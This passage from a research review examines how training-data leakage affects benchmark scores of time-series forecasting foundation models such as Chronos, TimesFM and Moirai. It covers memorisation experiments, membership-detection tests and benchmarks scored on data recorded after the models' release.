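| Chronos, small | Many datasets, including M4 | 0.103 | 0.662 |
| TimesFM | Many datasets, including M4 | 0.098 | 0.680 |
| N-BEATS | SarSim0 only | 0.096 | 0.602 |
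| PatchTST | SarSim0 only | 0.097 | 0.573 |
| Chronos, small | SarSim0 only | 0.100 | 0.608 |

On the competition data, simulated series were about as useful for training as real ones. N-BEATS matched ARIMA on WQL, but its MASE was slightly worse (0.869 against 0.843). The small Chronos model did slightly better on WQL when trained on simulated data instead of its original corpus, but slightly worse on MASE (0.896 against 0.882). On GIFT-Eval, all three simulation-trained networks clearly beat ARIMA, the type of model used to generate their basic training series.

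A foundation model thus seems able to roughly match ARIMA's accuracy on these benchmarks without training on real series, but it needs a good simulator. The same small Chronos model scores 0.113 on the competition data when trained on series from KernelSynth, an earlier simulator by Chronos's developers. That comparison favours SarSim0, because KernelSynth is so slow that the researchers used only 10 million of its series. But the simulator's design also matters. Without the step that combines two cycles, N-BEATS's WQL rises from 0.096 to 0.104, while leaving out the noise makes no difference on the competition data.

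Training on real data may still help somewhat on M4. In GIFT-Eval's economics and finance category, which is all M4, the released Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM models beat the PatchTST model trained on simulated data, with errors 3 to 7 percent lower for Chronos-Base, the large Moirai model and TimesFM. In the other six categories, PatchTST beats all three, except that Moirai leads on transport, where its training data included some of the test datasets.

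Leakage would produce this pattern, but a model could also learn something that SarSim0 lacks from real economic series other than M4, and the retrained Moirai did well on M4 without training on it. Training on a benchmark's data also doesn't always put a model ahead. Chronos and TimesFM both trained on GIFT-Eval's electricity data and still trail PatchTST on energy.

The developers also looked for monthly M4 series that SarSim0 fails to reproduce. The most unusual ones had sudden changes of level, isolated spikes or irregular calendar effects. Training data from SarSim0 therefore contains few breaks like the fall in the yearly Tourism series Y5.

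Simulated training data cannot contain the test windows, but benchmark scores can still influence the developers' choices. PatchTST's WQL on the competition data was 0.102 after 250,000 training steps and 0.097 after 500,000, and the main results use the longer run. The simulator settings seem to matter less, since N-BEATS's score stayed between 0.096 and 0.097 when the developers changed them one at a time.

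### Where the experiments conflict

Only the Moirai comparison changes the model's exposure to the benchmark while keeping its design fixed, but its datasets are unsuitable for judging M-competition scores. The other two experiments use suitable datasets but also change the rest of the training data. These two are not independent of each other, because ten of the retail study's eleven authors also worked on the simulation study.

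The two papers report different results for N-BEATS. ARIMA's average WQL on the competition data is 0.096 in both, so the scores should be comparable. N-BEATS scores 0.108 after training on retail and artificial series, but matches ARIMA's 0.096 after training on simulated series from SarSim0. Neither version was trained on the benchmark data, so leakage cannot explain the difference, and N-BEATS did not need that data to match ARIMA. The simulated series may be better training material, but the SarSim0 version also trained on about 67 times as many examples and could use up to 4,096 past observations instead of 48.

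TimesFM's scores conflict even more. In the retail study, its results average 0.071 when weighted by the number of series, far better than ARIMA. In the simulation study, it scores 0.098 on what should be the same test, slightly worse than ARIMA. The researchers may have used different versions of TimesFM or prepared the data differently. Until someone finds the cause, the large M4 advantage in the retail study is weak evidence that TimesFM benefited from leakage.

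The two papers' results for statistical methods also differ. ARIMA is hard to beat on the competition data but does badly on GIFT-Eval. Part of the reason may be that GIFT-Eval's organisers, Aksu and colleagues, gave the statistical methods at most 1,000 observations per series, and substituted the seasonal naive forecast's score whenever a method took longer than a day on a dataset. Many of GIFT-Eval's series are far longer than 1,000 observations, whereas nearly all the M1, M3 and Tourism histories are well under that limit.

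## Measuring leakage in a released model: the rain-gauge study

The retraining experiments could not isolate the effect of leakage. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) instead checked whether four released Chronos models forecast readings from rain gauges in their training data better than readings from similar gauges nearby.

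### Two groups of gauges

The American weather agency NOAA archives daily precipitation from thousands of gauges. Chronos's pretraining corpus includes a subset called the US Historical Climatology Network (USHCN), but not the other gauges in the same national network. Yang and colleagues took windows of 576 consecutive days, with 512 of history and 64 to forecast, because Chronos trains on windows of that length.

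| | Seen | Unseen | Post-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | USHCN | Others in the network | Others in the network |
| Period | 2010–2014 | 2010–2014 | From June 2024 |
| Windows | 299 | 300 | 1,055 |
| Dry days (%) | 71 | 72 | 74 |

Training files may not contain all of a dataset named in the list of training data, so Yang and colleagues compared each seen window with Chronos's released training files day by day, after converting hundredths of an inch to tenths of a millimetre. Of 300 windows, 299 matched on all 576 days. The researchers dropped the remaining window because the files lacked one of its days. The evidence that the unseen gauges are absent from the training data is weaker because it rests only on the list of datasets.

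Leakage affects the unseen gauges too. Half of them are within 39 km of a training gauge, and their rainfall typically has a correlation of 0.63 with same-day rainfall at a nearby training gauge. Meyer and colleagues would call this indirect leakage. The comparison therefore measures only what a model gains from a gauge's own record, beyond what it learned about the same storms from other gauges.

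Yang and colleagues also tested whether simple statistics, such as the share of dry days, could tell the groups apart without a model. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random window from one group scores higher than a random window from the other, so 0.5 means no difference. The seen and unseen groups scored 0.535, within the limit of 0.60 set in advance, but the post-release windows exceeded that limit against both groups (0.602 and 0.607). The newer rainfall was also easier to forecast, and this difference was about twice the one between the seen and unseen groups. Comparing old windows with new ones would therefore mostly have measured how rainfall differed between the decades.

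### Why MASE and WQL hardly changed

About 73 percent of the days in these records are dry, so Chronos's median forecast is zero on most days. An all-zero forecast has an average MASE of 0.6398 on this data, and the 46-million-parameter Chronos model scored exactly the same. The smallest model's MASE was identical to each larger model's on at least 97 percent of windows. WQL varied almost as little, with a median of 1.0000, the score of an all-zero forecast.

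A modest benefit from leakage would not have changed either score. The same could happen with slow-selling M5 products or quiet Uber zones, where equal scores on seen and unseen series would be weak evidence about leakage. Evaluators can check for this by scoring two models of very different sizes. If the models' scores agree on nearly every series, the scores mainly reflect the data.

Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, the loss that Chronos minimises in training. Chronos divides the range of possible values into about 4,000 bins and gives each bin a probability. With $p_t$ for the probability of the bin that contains the actual value on day $t$, the cross-entropy of a window is

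$$\text{CE} = -\sum_{t} \ln p_t$$

A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so a lower sum is better. The sum covers the 64 forecast days and an end-of-sequence marker. Yang and colleagues chose this measure only after seeing how MASE and WQL behaved, and they list that late choice as a limitation.

### The seen gauges were harder to forecast

All four models had higher cross-entropy on the seen windows than on the unseen ones, the opposite of what would be expected if training on a gauge's record had helped.

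| Chronos model (parameters) | Seen | Unseen | Gap | Gap after adjustment | Upper limit on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 141.44 | 136.92 | +4.52 | +2.59 | 5.2% |
| 46 million | 139.69 | 134.65 | +5.03 | +3.15 | 4.8% |
| 201 million | 133.34 | 128.68 | +4.66 | +2.82 | 4.9% |
| 709 million | 130.73 | 126.34 | +4.39 | +2.57 | 5.0% |

Harder data could hide a real advantage, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Their measure, $d$, is the average daily rain in the forecast period divided by the average day-to-day change in the history. This is also the MASE of an all-zero forecast, so it depends only on the data. It was 5.2 percent higher for the seen gauges. The network's founders chose USHCN gauges for their long, high-quality records and even spacing, and that choice may have favoured places with less predictable rain. The adjustment fits

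$$\text{CE} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{seen} + \gamma\, d + \varepsilon$$

where "seen" is 1 for training gauges and 0 for the others. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap that remains between windows of equal difficulty. The adjustment removed about two fifths of the original gap.

To find out how large an advantage could still be hidden by chance, the researchers redrew the set of gauges at random 10,000 times and recalculated $\beta$ each time. For the 46-million model, the 95 percent interval runs from −6.46 to 12.89. The lower end is the most favourable to leakage, and it represents an advantage of 4.8 percent of the unseen group's average of 134.65. An advantage that large would mean that the model gave the actual values about 10 percent more probability on average. When the researchers redrew whole blocks of neighbouring gauges, which record the same storms, the limits for the four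 models rose to between 5.2 and 5.7 percent.

These limits assume that cross-entropy rises linearly with $d$, that the two groups cover similar values of $d$, and that no other difference between the groups matters. Three other measures of difficulty gave lower limits, between 0.8 and 3.3 percent.

In a comparison that needs no difficulty measure, Yang and colleagues also ran five models from three other families (two versions each of Moirai and TimesFM, and Lag-Llama) whose published training lists do not include these gauges. Both groups of gauges should be equally new to these models, yet all five had higher loss on the USHCN gauges, by 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations. The gap for the four Chronos models was within that range, at 0.07 to 0.08, so the extra difficulty comes from the gauges.

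On average, the Chronos gap was slightly smaller than the other models' gaps. The difference could be a sign of leakage, but it is only 1.2 percent of cross-entropy, with an upper limit of 5.8 percent, and the interval includes zero. The comparison also assumes that the model families respond to difficulty in the same way, which is uncertain because TimesFM's loss follows $d$ much more closely than the other models' losses do.

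### An upper limit of 5 percent and a detectable effect of 11.5 percent

The study could reliably detect only a large effect. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 11.5 percent of cross-entropy. The 11.5 percent figure depends only on how noisy the comparison is, but the upper limit also depends on the estimated gap. The limit is 4.8 percent because the adjusted gap for the 46-million model fell in the direction opposite to leakage. If that gap had been exactly zero, an interval of the same width would have given a limit of about 7 percent.

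A study of this size could easily have missed an advantage of, for example, 8 percent. But such an advantage would rarely have produced the observed result, in which forecasts were worse for the seen gauges.

### How many copies does a model need to see?

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues put copies of rain records into training data themselves. They built a small corpus of 9,890 windows from other gauges, including copies of 180 selected windows, and continued training six released models on it for ten passes. They planted each selected window between 1 and 32 times, which gave 10 to 320 exposures, in one of three forms:

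- exact copies
- near-copies, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the original
- blends, in which the original made up 30 to 70 percent and another window the rest, much like Chronos's own training mixtures

Training on rainfall improves forecasts for all gauges, so the researchers counted a planted window as memorised only if its forecast improved more than forecasts for control windows, which they had never planted. Each combination of form and dose had ten planted windows. The researchers considered the effect detectable if at least four of the ten forecasts each improved more than 95 percent of the 400 control forecasts did, or if the average improvement of the ten differed significantly from the average for the controls.

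| Fewest exposures with a detectable effect | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 (8 in a finer test) | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 (9 in a finer test) | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

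The finer test scored the windows after every pass, so it also covered doses below ten. After a single exposure, neither of the two models in this test showed a detectable effect. With only ten windows per dose, however, the researchers could not rule out an effect in a sizeable minority of windows.

Moirai showed no memorisation even when the researchers raised its learning rate tenfold or scored it with TimesFM's loss. The released Moirai's lead over its retrained version is therefore less likely to come from memorised test values, although that lead was widest for the large model, which Yang and colleagues could not train stably.

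The thresholds are rough for all the models. The planted copies made up 19 percent of the corpus and came last in training, which made them easier to memorise than in normal pretraining. Learning rates also differed between the model families.

The rain-gauge result is unsurprising given how often Chronos probably saw these records during training. Yang and colleagues estimate from the published sampling scheme that each day of a USHCN record appeared in about 1.2 unmixed training windows and about 6 mixtures. The chance that a particular 576-day window appeared exactly in training was about 1 in 551.

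### What this means for M4 and Tourism

The rain records are unusually long, averaging 38,653 days, so random training windows rarely cover the same stretch twice. Most of the benchmark series in this report are far shorter. Nobody has measured their exposure, so the following estimate is inferred from the sampling scheme that Ansari and colleagues published.

About a third of Chronos's 10 million training series were unmixed, or roughly 119,000 for each of its 28 datasets. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 256 windows each and drew 90 percent of the windows from the 10 million series, so it used each series about 4.6 times. Each dataset therefore supplied roughly 550,000 unmixed training windows.

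| Dataset in Chronos's corpus | Series | Average history | Unmixed windows per series | Appearances of an average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | 6,090 | 38,653 | 90 | 1.2 |
| M4 monthly | 48,000 | 216 | 11 | 11 |
| M4 daily | 4,227 | 2,357 | 130 | 29 |
| M4 weekly | 359 | 1,022 | 1,500 | 800 |
| M4 hourly | 414 | 853 | 1,300 | 800 |
| Uber TLC hourly | 262 | 4,320 | 2,100 | 250 |
| Uber TLC daily | 262 | 174 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

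The sampler is set to draw stretches of 128 to 2,048 values, but many of these series are shorter than the stretch it is set to draw. The table assumes that the sampler then takes the whole series, which the Chronos paper does not specify. If it skips short series instead, the figures for monthly M4 and daily Uber TLC would be much lower.

A typical monthly M4 history fits into one training window, so the model would have seen the same complete sequence about 11 times. In the planting experiment, the largest Chronos model began to memorise exact copies after 8 to 10 exposures, and the 46-million-parameter model after 20. The number of exposures to the daily Uber histories would be far above both thresholds. Chronos may therefore have memorised parts of these histories, and the low limit from the rain gauges is no evidence against this.

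Chronos's developers held out the test windows, so memorising one series' history helps only if it contains another series' test values. This is the case for the hourly Uber counts and some of the matching M4 series that the Tartu team found. Chronos did not detectably benefit from planted near-copies, but many of the M4 matches are closer than those copies were. Chronos also divides each series by its average size before training, which makes a copy that differs only in scale equivalent to an exact one.

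TimesFM's M4 scores deserve more suspicion because the model trained on M4, its published schedule implies several passes over the corpus, and in the planting experiment it responded to near-copies and blends as well as to exact copies.

Only indirect leakage could affect Chronos's Tourism scores. Leakage is a greater concern for models trained on GIFT-Eval's corpus, which includes most of the yearly Tourism series in full. Even the longest of these series can fit in a single training window, which then contains all four test values. How often this happens depends on the sampler. If a developer added monthly Tourism, including its test windows, to Chronos's training scheme as a 29th dataset, each series would appear in full more than a thousand times.

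Moirai was also trained on Tourism, but its small version memorised nothing in the planting experiment, so exposure may have helped it little. But that experiment used only 576-day rain records. A yearly series with 20 values of history is much harder for a model to recognise, though it also contains much less to memorise. Researchers could plant series of that length to find out which effect matters more.

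### Can outsiders detect membership?

A test that needs only the model would let outsiders check what developers declare. Yang and colleagues tried four such tests on the rain gauges. The first used the plain loss, and the second averaged the loss over only the fifth of the values to which the model gave the lowest probability. The third adjusted the loss for difficulty, and the fourth compared it with a reference model's loss. All four had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing. On planted exact copies, all four were almost perfect after 320 exposures, but after 20 only the comparison with a reference model worked well (AUROC 0.89).

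Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look for whole datasets instead of single windows. Their method rests on the idea that a model needs little adjustment to learn data it already knows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the dataset for ten passes, recording how much its loss falls and how far its weights move.
2. Divide the relative fall in loss by the distance the weights moved. If the loss falls by 40 percent while the weights move 2 units, the efficiency is 0.2.
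3. Do the same with four reference models that have never trained on time series, because an easy dataset is quick to learn even for a model that has not seen it.
4. Turn the differences and ratios between the model and the references into a single score by logistic regression. Set the threshold so high that the method accuses no dataset in the calibration set that is believed to be clean.

Li and colleagues tested this on six foundation models and 137 datasets. The average balanced accuracy was 0.603, where guessing gives 0.5. The average Matthews correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, was 0.125. Pooling all the verdicts raised the correlation to 0.498, but this may partly reflect differences between the models. According to the labels, three models had trained on at least 85 percent of the datasets and the other three on less than 15 percent.

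The method also labeled 97.3 percent of the cases clean on a benchmark assembled after the models' release. This shows that it produces few false positives, but a test that labeled every case clean would have scored 100 percent.

Some of the labels, which Li and colleagues took from the developers' documentation, are wrong. They count 19 datasets as training data for Chronos, but Ansari and colleagues kept at least seven of these for zero-shot tests, including M5, monthly Tourism and the yearly and quarterly M4 sets. The labels are probably wrong because the data collection released with Chronos contains both training and zero-shot datasets. These errors make the measured accuracy hard to interpret, and an auditor should not use the method to settle a dispute about a single dataset.

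Yang and colleagues tested only one part of TSFMAudit, weight movement, which Li and colleagues had found to be the weakest signal on its own. This signal did not identify the rain gauges in Chronos's corpus. The weights moved slightly more for the seen gauges than for the unseen ones, the opposite of what membership should produce. Movement did fall for planted copies, by more than half at the highest dose.

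### Language models recall values by date

Leakage is much easier to detect in general-purpose language models. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) gave several of them the name of a public series and a month, and asked for the value. For the monthly return of the American stock market above the interest rate, answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.99 and 0.97 with the published figures. Both models did at least as well on American unemployment and inflation. They were far less accurate on five less familiar return series from the same data library as the stock market series, so their accuracy on the familiar series did not come simply from guessing plausible numbers.

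This recall can make a model appear to have forecasting skill. Kotawala gave Sonnet only a date and asked it to score market sentiment for that month. The scores had a correlation of 0.74 with actual returns, but the correlation fell to 0.02 after Kotawala controlled for the returns that the model recalled.

Kotawala also trained a small language model on invented monthly values. When each value appeared once in the training text, the model ranked the true value first among the candidates 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. This rose to 67 percent with five mentions and 93 percent with 20. Training ran for eight passes, so five mentions amount to 40 exposures, close to the threshold for the 46-million-parameter Chronos model. After 40 exposures, the model's written answers still had almost no correlation with the true values, and only its probabilities showed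 that it had memorized them. This is another reason to prefer cross-entropy to MASE when looking for leakage.

*Recall Residualisation* (2026) applies the same correction to five language models on four public benchmarks. Correlations of up to 0.93 between the models' signals and the true values fell to 0.17 or less once recall was removed. Dedicated time-series foundation models, given only the preceding numbers for the same months, did about as well as a simple model that predicts each value from the previous one. They should have done far better if they had recalled the values.

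The difference probably comes from the input. Chronos, for example, receives no series name and ignores dates, so it can recognise a series only by its numbers. A forecasting pipeline that gives names and dates to a language model could lose that protection. Information about what happened in New York in June 2015 is public, so an evaluator testing such a pipeline on Uber TLC should remove the labels and dates first.

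## Tests on data recorded after the models were released

Evaluators who score a model only on observations recorded after its release do not need to know what its pretraining corpus contained, because those observations cannot have leaked into training, either directly or through related series from the same weeks. Meyer and colleagues recommend such tests for this reason. The M6 competition tested human teams this way in 2022, and researchers have since begun testing foundation models the same way.

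### Thirteen methods, one forecast origin

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared thirteen methods from a forecast origin of 1 January 2026: four statistical methods, six pretrained models and three machine-learning models that they trained on each dataset (LightGBM and two neural networks, N-BEATS and an LSTM).

The data come from institutions that publish new figures continuously. They consist of 500 series each of daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views, 300 of hourly weather, 379 of hourly air quality, 46 of hourly Danish electricity data and 29 of daily exchange rates. The forecast horizons are the same as M4's (14 days, 13 weeks or 48 hours), except that the monthly horizon is 8 months instead of 18 because only eight complete months had passed. The daily MASE values are still not comparable with M4's because Moghadasi and Ghaderi use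 a season length of seven and M4 used one.

| MASE | Best statistical method | Best model trained on the data | Best pretrained model from before 2026 | TimesFM 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.695 (TimesFM 2.5) | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.089 (TimesFM 2.5) | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 0.623 |
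| Weather | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 1.069 |
| Air quality | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 0.901 |
| Electricity | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | 2.418 |

A pretrained model had the best average rank in six of the seven groups. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five of these as wins, because on exchange rates no method, including the seasonal naive forecast, differed significantly from any other. Theta ranked first in the remaining group, electricity, but the leading pretrained models were not significantly worse.

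The five wins are over statistical methods, and networks trained on the data came much closer. On air quality, Chronos-2's MASE is 13 percent below ARIMA's but only 1 percent below that of N-BEATS. The largest gain in the study, 28 percent on weekly Wikipedia data, shrinks to 11 percent against the LSTM. With 13 methods and 300 series, average ranks must differ by about 1.05 places to be significantly different under the usual test, and on weather N-BEATS is only 0.83 places behind Chronos-2. Wikipedia page views are the only data on which the pretrained models clearly beat these networks.

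The single forecast origin is a serious weakness. The hourly groups cover 1 and 2 January, so the electricity result comes from 46 Danish series on a public holiday and the day after. All 29 exchange rates are against the euro and tend to move together. The weekly Wikipedia forecasts start right after Christmas, and the statistical methods couldn't correct for the holidays because they used a season length of one and so had no yearly pattern.

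The pretrained models' prediction intervals also tended to be too narrow. Averaged over the seven groups, intervals meant to contain 80 percent of the actual values contained 71 percent for Moirai 2.0 and 89 percent for Theta. The paper's figures include exceptions to this split between pretrained and statistical models, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as consistent in every field. ARIMA's intervals contained 72 percent of the values on weather, and those of TimesFM 2.5 contained 82 percent on daily Wikipedia data.

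### One model came out too late

The design requires every model to be older than the test data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models came out before 1 January 2026, but only five did. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) dates Chronos-Bolt to November 2024, Moirai 2.0 to August 2025, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 to October 2025. The exception is TimesFM 3.0, which Google announced on 31 August 2026 (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*), when nearly all the test values were already public.

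TimesFM 3.0 probably did not train on data from 2026. Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, most of GIFT-Eval's training corpus, and artificial data. None of the listed data extends into 2026. However, this evidence is the developer's own account, and testing on later data is supposed to remove the need to rely on such accounts. The card also can't show whether Google used recent data to choose between trial versions.

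The main result holds without TimesFM 3.0. A pretrained model still has the lowest MASE in the same five groups, and Theta still leads on electricity.

### Is familiarity with a field a form of leakage?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi next asked why the pretrained models' advantage varied so much. Neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor a measure of randomness explained it. Weather was the most seasonal group but had a smaller gain than Wikipedia, and exchange rates were as irregular as the Wikipedia series but had no gain. The seasonal measure was limited, though, because with a season length of one it could not detect yearly patterns in the weekly data.

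They then tested whether TimesFM's training data helped it forecast Wikipedia page views from 2026. Wikipedia page views make up most of its corpus, on the order of 100 billion values up to late 2023. If this training helps, TimesFM should do better relative to other pretrained models on Wikipedia series than on other series. They ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared the two TimesFM models with the three from the Chronos family. TimesFM's average rank was 0.53 places better than that of the Chronos models on the Wikipedia series and 0.09 places better on the rest. Both families forecast the same series, so a difference in difficulty cannot by itself explain this result.

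The effect is small. TimesFM's lead is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen series from the other fields about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The reported significance (p < 0.00001) assumes that all 2,254 series are independent, but 1,500 of them come from one website, and the test effectively compares one field with four others.

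The age of the models could be another explanation, because two of the three Chronos models date from 2024. Comparing only Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, which appeared within weeks of each other, largely removes this problem:

| Average rank among all 13 methods | TimesFM 2.5 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 4.64 | 5.29 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 4.98 | 5.31 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 5.22 | 5.20 |
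| Weather | 6.17 | 5.48 |
| Air quality | 5.89 | 5.76 |
| Electricity | 6.89 | 5.78 |
| Exchange rates | 5.93 | 6.28 |

TimesFM 2.5 is ahead on daily and weekly page views and behind on weather, which fits the explanation that models do better on kinds of data they were trained on. The tie on monthly page views fits less well, since TimesFM also trained on monthly page views.

The Chronos models are also an imperfect control. The first Chronos trained on daily views of 100,000 Wikipedia pages, so the comparison is between heavy and lighter exposure. Its corpus also included ERA5, as Yang and colleagues point out. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi took their weather series from it. If Chronos-2's corpus kept that data, its first place on weather may be a second case of familiarity.

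However, training on data from a field does not guarantee that a model will forecast that field well. According to *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026), Chronos-2's training data included five energy datasets, yet the model ranked behind Theta on electricity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore go too far when they conclude that the models' training fields explain the order of the results.

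A model's general knowledge of a field should not count as leakage. Page views from before 2024 contain no information about what people looked up in January 2026, and training on them makes a model more useful for forecasting page views. But the benefit may not carry over to other fields, so an average score that includes Wikipedia data is a poor guide to how well a model will forecast, say, factory sensor readings. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction by excluding general familiarity with American weather from their limit on leakage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want benchmarks to hold out whole fields as well as dates, which is possible only if developers disclose their training data in detail.

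### Why new scores cannot be compared with old ones

The rain-gauge study did not measure leakage by comparing a model's score on an old benchmark with its score on new data, because the later rainfall was easier to forecast. This lowered the 46-million-parameter Chronos model's cross-entropy by about 8 percent. If the later rainfall had been harder to forecast, the comparison would have looked like evidence of leakage.

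Dividing a model's error by a baseline's partly corrects for changes in difficulty. Suppose a model's error rises from 8 on old series to 10 on new ones, while Theta's rises from 10 to 12.5. The model seems 25 percent worse on the new series, but its error is 0.8 times Theta's on both sets. This correction works only if the change in difficulty affects both methods by the same proportion, which is often not the case. Qiao and colleagues found that Toto ranked third on series whose statistical properties drift over time but sixth on stable ones. A new period with more drift would therefore improve Toto's relative score even if leakage stayed the same.

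The objection does not apply to comparisons of several models on the same new series, because all the models are tested under the same conditions. Such a comparison shows which model forecast best in that period, but not how much of a model's earlier score came from leakage.

### A preregistered test on carbon intensity

Nicolaysen's study includes both an old test and a new one. It forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity (grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour) for the next 96 hours in nine Norwegian and Swedish price zones. The pretrained models are Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which the French company Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. The baselines are a seasonal ARIMA model and a set of decision trees. Before forecasting with the pretrained models, Nicolaysen registered the design, the analysis code and the smallest difference that each test could reliably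 detect, which left little room to adjust the analysis to the results.

| | 2025 data | After 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast origins | 361 | 14 |
| Reduction in MAPE compared with the baselines (percentage points) | 0.95 to 1.35 | 0.73 to 1.33 |
| Smallest detectable difference (percentage points) | 0.41 | 2.99 |

The pretrained models clearly won on the 2025 data, but Nicolaysen could not rule out leakage. They also did better on the new data, but the differences were too small to establish with 14 forecast origins, so Nicolaysen reports them as "not determined". If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of origins, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 125 daily origins, or four months. Evaluators who test a model as soon as it is released will therefore usually have too little data.

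Nicolaysen also checked whether the models' advantage was larger on the 2025 data, as would be expected from leakage. The difference was below the registered threshold, but the check had little statistical power. In both tests, the baselines' training data ended about a year before the first forecast, while the pretrained models received the latest 8,192 hours as input. Baselines fitted to more recent data might have performed closer to the pretrained models.

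### Collections of unfamiliar data: TIME and TempusBench

Qiao and colleagues introduced the TIME benchmark in February 2026. Instead of the familiar datasets, it uses 50 that other benchmarks have rarely or never used. It has 98 tasks, each with a horizon chosen to suit the application, and it scores forecasts from successive forecast origins. The organisers screened the data for long gaps, pure noise and extreme errors, which should prevent some of the problems with the older collections.

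The TIME paper describes its benchmark as free from data leakage, but the design cannot ensure this. The data are "fresh" in the sense that they are new to benchmarks, and the observations need not be newer than the models. Some come from public repositories and past competitions, where developers could have found them earlier. Overlap with training data is therefore still possible, though much less likely than with M4 or Tourism.

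Qiao and colleagues tested twelve foundation models, and Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex did best. Newer versions consistently beat older ones from the same developer, which the researchers take as evidence of real progress instead of overfitting to old benchmarks. This is plausible because few developers can have tuned their models to these datasets before TIME existed. However, the only baseline was the seasonal naive forecast, so Theta or ARIMA might have won some of the tasks. A model could also score well with a poor forecast. TimesFM 2.5, for example, had a MASE of 0.66 on a series whose spikes it missed entirely.

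The protection weakens with every model released after the benchmark. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that by May, three versions of Toto 2.0 had taken the top three places on every TIME measure. In August, Jain and Sen reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models. Both teams could have scored trial versions on TIME before choosing one to release, though neither result suggests cheating. Two of TIME's ten authors work at Datadog, which develops Toto.

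*TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 73 datasets and 53 forecasting models. It also tunes every method that has adjustable settings, so that baselines don't perform badly just because they were poorly tuned. The 73 datasets come from only about 40 sources; for example, five tasks use the same record of Indian gold prices.

Goktas and colleagues state that no open foundation model has any of the datasets in its training corpus, but most of the datasets come from public sites such as Kaggle and the American economic database FRED. One task uses the weekly federal funds rate, the interest rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. FRED-MD, which is part of GIFT-Eval's training corpus, normally includes monthly values of the same rate, so a model trained on that corpus may have learned from the series at another frequency.

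On tasks with a single series, TiRex won 72.6 percent of its comparisons with other models, followed by a second version of TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 (70.3 percent), Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2. The results for Theta and Sundial look wrong, probably because of errors in how the researchers ran the two methods. Theta did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, although it did better in six of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's seven groups. Sundial, a recent foundation model, won only about 3 percent of its comparisons.

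Goktas and colleagues expect their datasets to end up in training corpora eventually, and they are working on a version with continually updated data.

### Live benchmarks

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each model has to forecast the next day, week or month before the outcome exists. The benchmark tracks activity in 400 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting new issues, proposed changes, uploads and stars. Because the test values don't exist yet, they can't leak into the training data, and developers can't repeatedly tune their models on them. The benchmark also supplies new test windows for as long as someone keeps it running. Models may still have trained on earlier activity from the same projects, because GitHub's history is public.

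The first results run to 12 February 2026. Garza and colleagues divide each error by the error from always predicting zero activity, so a value above 1 means the forecast did worse than that baseline. CRPS is closely related to WQL.

| Median relative error | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.609 | 1.055 |
| TiRex | 0.757 | 2.270 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.786 | 2.153 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.789 | 2.341 |
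| Seasonal naive | 1.272 | 2.950 |
| Theta (optimised version) | 1.522 | 2.494 |

All four foundation models outperform the statistical methods on MASE. But even TimesFM has a CRPS above 1, so no model beat the all-zero forecast on that measure. Many of the series must be mostly zeros, which makes the benchmark a poor guide to performance on regular data. The results cover only a few forecast origins per frequency, and the first monthly origin, 1 October 2025, is before the release of Chronos-2. Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to change as more results come in.

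*TS-Arena* (2025), a live platform for energy data, has been running for longer, and its organisers have reported on a full year of operation. It requires forecasts to be registered before the data exist. The platform builds up a long record for established models and can quickly show whether new ones are competitive.

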